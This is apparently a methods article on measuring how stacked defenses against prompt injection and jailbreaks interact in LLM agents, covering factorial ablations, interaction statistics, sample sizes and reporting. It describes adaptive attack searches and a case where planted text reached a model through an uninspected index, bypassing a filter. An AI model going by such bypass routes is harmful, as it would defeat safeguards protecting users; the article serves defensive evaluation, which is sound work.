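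A fractional factorial saves runs by testing only a chosen part of the full design. In the invented example, the estimated effect of the action check is the average rate without it minus the average with it. This estimate is 20 attacks in one half of the design, 5 in the other, and 12.5 across all eight configurations. The halves give different estimates because neither can separate the action check's effect from the redundancy between the other two layers.

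Testing a larger fraction of the possible combinations works better. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes an ablation of four coding-agent components that used eight of the 16 combinations. That design separates each component's own effect from every two-component interaction. But it mixes the interactions with one another in pairs, so the same design couldn't show which two of four defense layers conflict. With five layers, a well-chosen 16 of the 32 combinations can separate all the two-layer interactions, if no interaction involves three or more layers.

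That condition may not hold for defenses. In Chen and colleagues' 66-variant experiment, benign task completion was at least 75% with any two of Delimiters, SecInfer and CommandSans, but only 50% with all three.

A stack of k layers in a fixed order has 2^k subsets, or 8,192 for 13 layers. The number grows much faster if the order can vary. That experiment's 13 defenses can form 19,045 ordered stacks of up to four layers, and testing each stack 280 times would take more than five million runs.

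A full factorial is therefore realistic for a stack of three or four layers. With more candidates, a researcher could start by testing the undefended agent, each layer alone and each pair in one order, which comes to 92 configurations for 13 defenses. The researcher would then test every subset of the few stacks that look worth deploying.

### What "off" means

Turning off a layer is ambiguous if it gets only the cases that earlier layers could not settle, rather than every message, because those cases still have to be handled somehow. For example, if the assistant's filter sends borderline emails to an AI judge, removing the judge could mean delivering all of those emails or blocking all of them.

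Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş measured how much the definition of "off" matters when removing a small classifier from BARBICAN, their research group's gateway for checking agents' tool calls. Of 25,000 prompts, 7,453 were borderline and went to the classifier. Removing it changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on the definition.

They then left the classifier in place but replaced its output with a constant, such as "benign". This test showed that the classifier's output could change at most 152 decisions, because the gateway blocked almost all borderline inputs regardless of that output. All 152 were attacks, so the classifier could not have prevented any legitimate request from being blocked. Even a much stronger classifier barely changed the gateway's decisions.

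An ablation should specify what happens to a layer's inputs when the layer is off. If a layer receives only selected cases, the ablation should also include a version of that layer that always gives the same answer. A similar test for a cleaner would replace it with code that accepts and returns text in the same format but edits nothing. If the task still failed, the fault would be in the connecting code, not the cleaner's edits.

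### Tasks, repeat runs and logs

Every configuration should run the same tasks, because comparing results task by task can reveal differences that are hard to see in the overall rates. In the jailbreak tests by Alotaibi and Ahmed, the 95% intervals for ASR with and without the perturbation aggregator overlapped slightly. When they matched the attempts by goal and run, 43 succeeded only without the aggregator and 15 only with it. A split that uneven would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0003).

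The undefended system needs more than two runs to show how much results vary by chance. For Llama-2, the first two runs gave a correlation of 0.504 between repeated attacks, and no pair of safeguards had a higher correlation. A third run lowered the average to 0.304, which eight pairs exceeded. Random variation also came from outside the attack search. When Alotaibi and Ahmed reran identical prompts with random sampling turned off, 6.3% of the responses changed. Their automated grader gave a different verdict on 4.7% of repeated judgments.

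Each attack search also needs its own random seed. If two layers never block anything and their searches share a seed, both searches will produce the same prompts, and the layers will seem to fail together.

The logs should record which model answered each call, because a change of model can go unnoticed, as it did in the study of memory defenses. In Yang's tests, an older Opus version that nobody had requested judged 79% of the harmful actions in one set and 32% in another, so a difference between the sets could have come from the judging model. The requested name is not enough, because a provider can change which version a general name refers to.

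Firing counts record how often each layer received a case, how often it acted and what verdict it gave. In He's main experiment, the answer-checking layer never found that an answer contradicted its source. It refused answers only because it could not confirm them, so its refusals do not show that it detected tampering.

Handoff logs should record each layer's input and output, along with parsing errors and fallback decisions. They can also reveal routes around a layer. In one test, leaving a legitimate document off the filter's approved list did not measurably reduce accuracy. This did not show that the filter was harmless, because the document's wording still reached the model through descriptions in an automatically built index that no layer inspected, as did the planted text.

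Finally, researchers should test both orders of any two layers that can run in either order. In the 66-variant matrix, each pair ran in only one order. Testing the second order adds a fifth configuration to the four that a pair needs. If the two orders give different results, each order needs its own label.

### Fixed attacks, then fresh searches

Chen and colleagues recommend testing every configuration against the same fixed attacks, then running adaptive attacks on the complete stack in its actual order. Using the same attack text in the first step makes differences between configurations easier to attribute to the layers.

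To benchmark adaptive attacks, the researcher needs to run a separate, fresh search for attacks against the undefended agent, each layer alone and the full stack. Every search should have the same number of attempts, the same feedback and the same starting prompts.

A safeguard can look harmful if the attacker's prompts are optimized for longer against the defended system than against the undefended one. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked Llama-2, 15% of attacks succeeded without defenses and 50% succeeded with the perturbation aggregator. But the search against the aggregator started from the final prompts of the undefended search, so it had more time to improve them. When they used the prompts from the aggregator search on both systems, the rates were 42% without defenses and 53% with the aggregator, so better prompts explain most of the original gap.

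Chen and colleagues took attacks tailored to a stack of defenses and replayed them on the undefended agent. Attacks tailored to the undefended agent would probably succeed more often, so the replay rate can't stand in for the undefended rate in the benchmark.

The search must also be long enough. Deep and colleagues saw some of their defenses fail late, and therefore warn that tests of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds can greatly overestimate a defense.

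### Estimating the interaction

With the four rates for a pair, the interaction is

I = ln(p12 × p0 / (p1 × p2))

Here p12 is the pair's observed ASR, and p0, p1 and p2 are the undefended and single-layer rates, as before. The interaction is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the observed rate to the benchmark. It is zero if the pair matches the benchmark, negative if it does better and positive if it does worse. The redundant filter and cleaner have an interaction of ln 2, or about 0.69.

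If x is the number of successful attacks in each configuration and every configuration has n independent runs, the standard error is approximately

SE = √(1/x0 + 1/x1 + 1/x2 + 1/x12 − 4/n)

Delimiters and ToolFilter provide a real example. In 240 runs each, 32 attacks succeeded with no defense, 27 with Delimiters, 10 with ToolFilter and one with both:

I = ln(1 × 32 / (27 × 10)) ≈ −2.13

SE = √(1/32 + 1/27 + 1/10 + 1/1 − 4/240) ≈ 1.07

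The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −4.24 to −0.03. The pair let through about 12% as many attacks as the benchmark predicts, but anything from 1% to 97% is plausible. The interval barely excludes zero, so this is weak evidence that the pair beats the benchmark.

Even that interval depends heavily on the single success against the pair, which contributes about 86% of the variance. One more success would have changed the estimate to −1.44, with an interval from −3.02 to 0.14. The formula is also unreliable for such small counts. Resampling the runs would not help much, because more than a third of the resamples would contain no successes against the pair.

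The runs also aren't independent, because each task is repeated under six attack wordings. If results for the same task have a correlation of 0.3, then 240 runs in groups of six carry about as much information as 96 independent ones. Using the same tasks in every configuration makes comparisons between configurations more precise, because some of the variation in difficulty cancels out. The published rates don't show which effect is larger. Researchers with the run-level records can find out by resampling whole tasks, keeping each task's results from all four configurations together.

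Adding the second sample that Chen and colleagues ran for the undefended agent and the pair gives an estimate of −2.16, with an interval from −3.73 to −0.60, which excludes zero. However, this pair was one of the most striking of 27, and a standard correction for 27 comparisons widens the interval to −4.65 to 0.32, which includes zero again.

For a stack of k layers, the interaction becomes

I = ln(p_stack × p0^(k−1) / (p1 × p2 × … × pk))

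An error in the undefended rate now counts k − 1 times. In a four-layer stack, it contributes nine times as much to the variance as it would for a pair, so the undefended agent should get extra runs.

### How many runs are enough

A rough sample size for each of a pair's four configurations is

n = 7.85 × V / I²

V is the sum of (1 − p) / p over the four expected rates, and I is the smallest interaction the researcher wants to detect. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The next table shows the number of runs needed to detect a pair that lets through half as many attacks as the benchmark predicts.

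| Undefended | Each layer alone | Benchmark | Pair | Runs per configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30%, 30% | 15% | 7.5% | 290 |
| 40% | 20%, 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 870 |
| 13.3% | 11.3%, 4.2% | 3.5% | 1.8% | 1,520 |
| 0.8% | 0.4%, 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 26,500 |

The third row uses the measured rates for Delimiters and ToolFilter, and requires more than six times the 240 runs those defenses had. The last row starts from the undefended rate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Stronger attacks reduce the number of runs needed by far more than a larger budget could add. If attacks succeed on about half of undefended runs, 300 to 900 runs per configuration is a usable target for interactions of this size.

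Showing that two layers match the benchmark takes more runs. No experiment can prove an exact match, so the researcher has to rule out a shortfall larger than the tolerance. In the second row, suppose the pair's true rate equals the benchmark of 5% and the tolerance allows a rate up to 1.5 times that, or 7.5%. The researcher then needs about 1,600 runs per configuration for an 80% chance of ruling out a higher rate.

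Utility is easier to measure because most benign tasks succeed. In the earlier office example, the pair should complete about 68% of tasks. Detecting a drop to 50% would take about 160 benign runs per configuration, which is still four times the 40 used in the 66-variant experiment.

All these figures depend on the runs being independent. Repeating a task under different wordings adds less information than using a new task, so a researcher who can do more runs should add tasks before adding wordings.

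### How the choice of scale can change the verdict

The multiplicative benchmark compares ratios, but a researcher could also compare differences or odds. Odds are the chance that an attack succeeds divided by the chance that it fails. Suppose 80% of attacks succeed with no defense, 60% with either layer alone and 42% with both.

| Scale | Calculation | Expected rate | Observed 42% is |
|---|---|---|---|
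| Difference | 80 − 20 − 20 | 40% | Worse |
| Ratio | 60 × 60 / 80 | 45% | Better |
| Odds | 1.5 × 1.5 / 4 = 0.56 | 36% | Worse |

The layers compose on the ratio scale but fall short on the other two. Each calculation is valid under its own assumption about how independent layers combine. Ratios suit defenses that each stop a fixed share of the attacks reaching them. Differences can predict impossible rates, such as −10% from the 40%, 20% and 10% in the office example.

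A weakness of ratios is that the prediction depends on whether the researcher counts successful or failed attacks. In the table's example, the failure rates are 20%, 40% and 40%. Multiplying those in the same way predicts that 80% of attacks will fail, so 20% will succeed instead of 45%. Odds give the same prediction whichever the researcher counts. When all the success rates are low, odds and ratios of successful attacks give nearly the same prediction.

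The researcher should choose the scale before seeing the results and publish the four underlying rates, so that others can try a different one.

### When a layer's rate is zero

If no attack gets past one layer, as with the chatbot's output filter, the ablation can't show what the other layers add. The benchmark for any stack containing that layer is zero, so the interaction is undefined.

The true rate can also be substantial when the observed rate is zero. Chen and colleagues calculate that zero successes in 40 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 8.8%. Adding a small number such as 0.5 to every count makes the formula usable with zero counts, but the result then depends largely on the number added.

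A better solution is to strengthen the attacks until each layer lets some through. If one layer still blocks them all, the researcher can score the other layers just before it acts, or test them with it turned off, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did with their guard model. They also suggest two quick runs before the main experiment, one with attacks on the undefended system and one with benign prompts. If almost no attack succeeds, or the system already refuses most benign prompts, that system is a poor choice for this kind of test.

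### Choosing a label

The decision needs a second comparison, between the stack and its best single layer:

L = ln(p_stack / p_best)

A positive L means the stack is less secure than the best layer alone. Choosing the best layer from the data used to calculate L makes the stack look slightly worse than it is, because that layer's lowest observed rate may be partly due to chance. Choosing it on a separate sample avoids this.

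In the table, "tolerance" is the natural logarithm of the limit set at the start, so a limit of 1.5 times the benchmark becomes about 0.41. The first row that fits gives the security label, and utility gets a separate label.

| Result | Label |
|---|---|
| Almost no attack succeeds undefended, or a single layer has no successes against it | Undecided: use stronger attacks |
| One layer has no effect alone, and the stack only matches the other | Undecided: compose and overlap predict the same rate |
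| The whole interval for L is above zero | Interfere |
| The whole interval for I is below the tolerance | Compose |
| The whole interval for I is above the tolerance, and the whole interval for L is below it | Overlap |
| Any other combination of intervals | Undecided: run more tasks |
| Benign utility is clearly below that of the better layer | Interfere on utility, whatever the security label |
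| Benign utility is also clearly below the proportional benchmark | Interfere on utility, with the layers worsening each other's losses |

Security results need separate labels for fixed and adaptive attacks. Delimiters and ToolFilter narrowly qualify as composing against fixed attacks if the researcher had planned to test only that pair. Whether they compose against adaptive attacks is undecided, because nobody has searched equally hard for attacks on the undefended agent and on each layer alone.

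A published ablation should include at least these numbers:

- runs, distinct tasks and successful attacks for the undefended agent, each layer alone and the full stack, with fixed and adaptive attacks listed separately
- benign utility, attacked utility and refusals for the same configurations
- I and L with their 95% intervals, the tolerance, and the number of stacks compared
- results for each order tested, and what happened to a layer's inputs when it was off
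- how many cases each layer received and how many it acted on
- the number of attempts each attack search had for each goal
- the number of calls that each model version answered, and the range of results across repeat runs of the undefended agent
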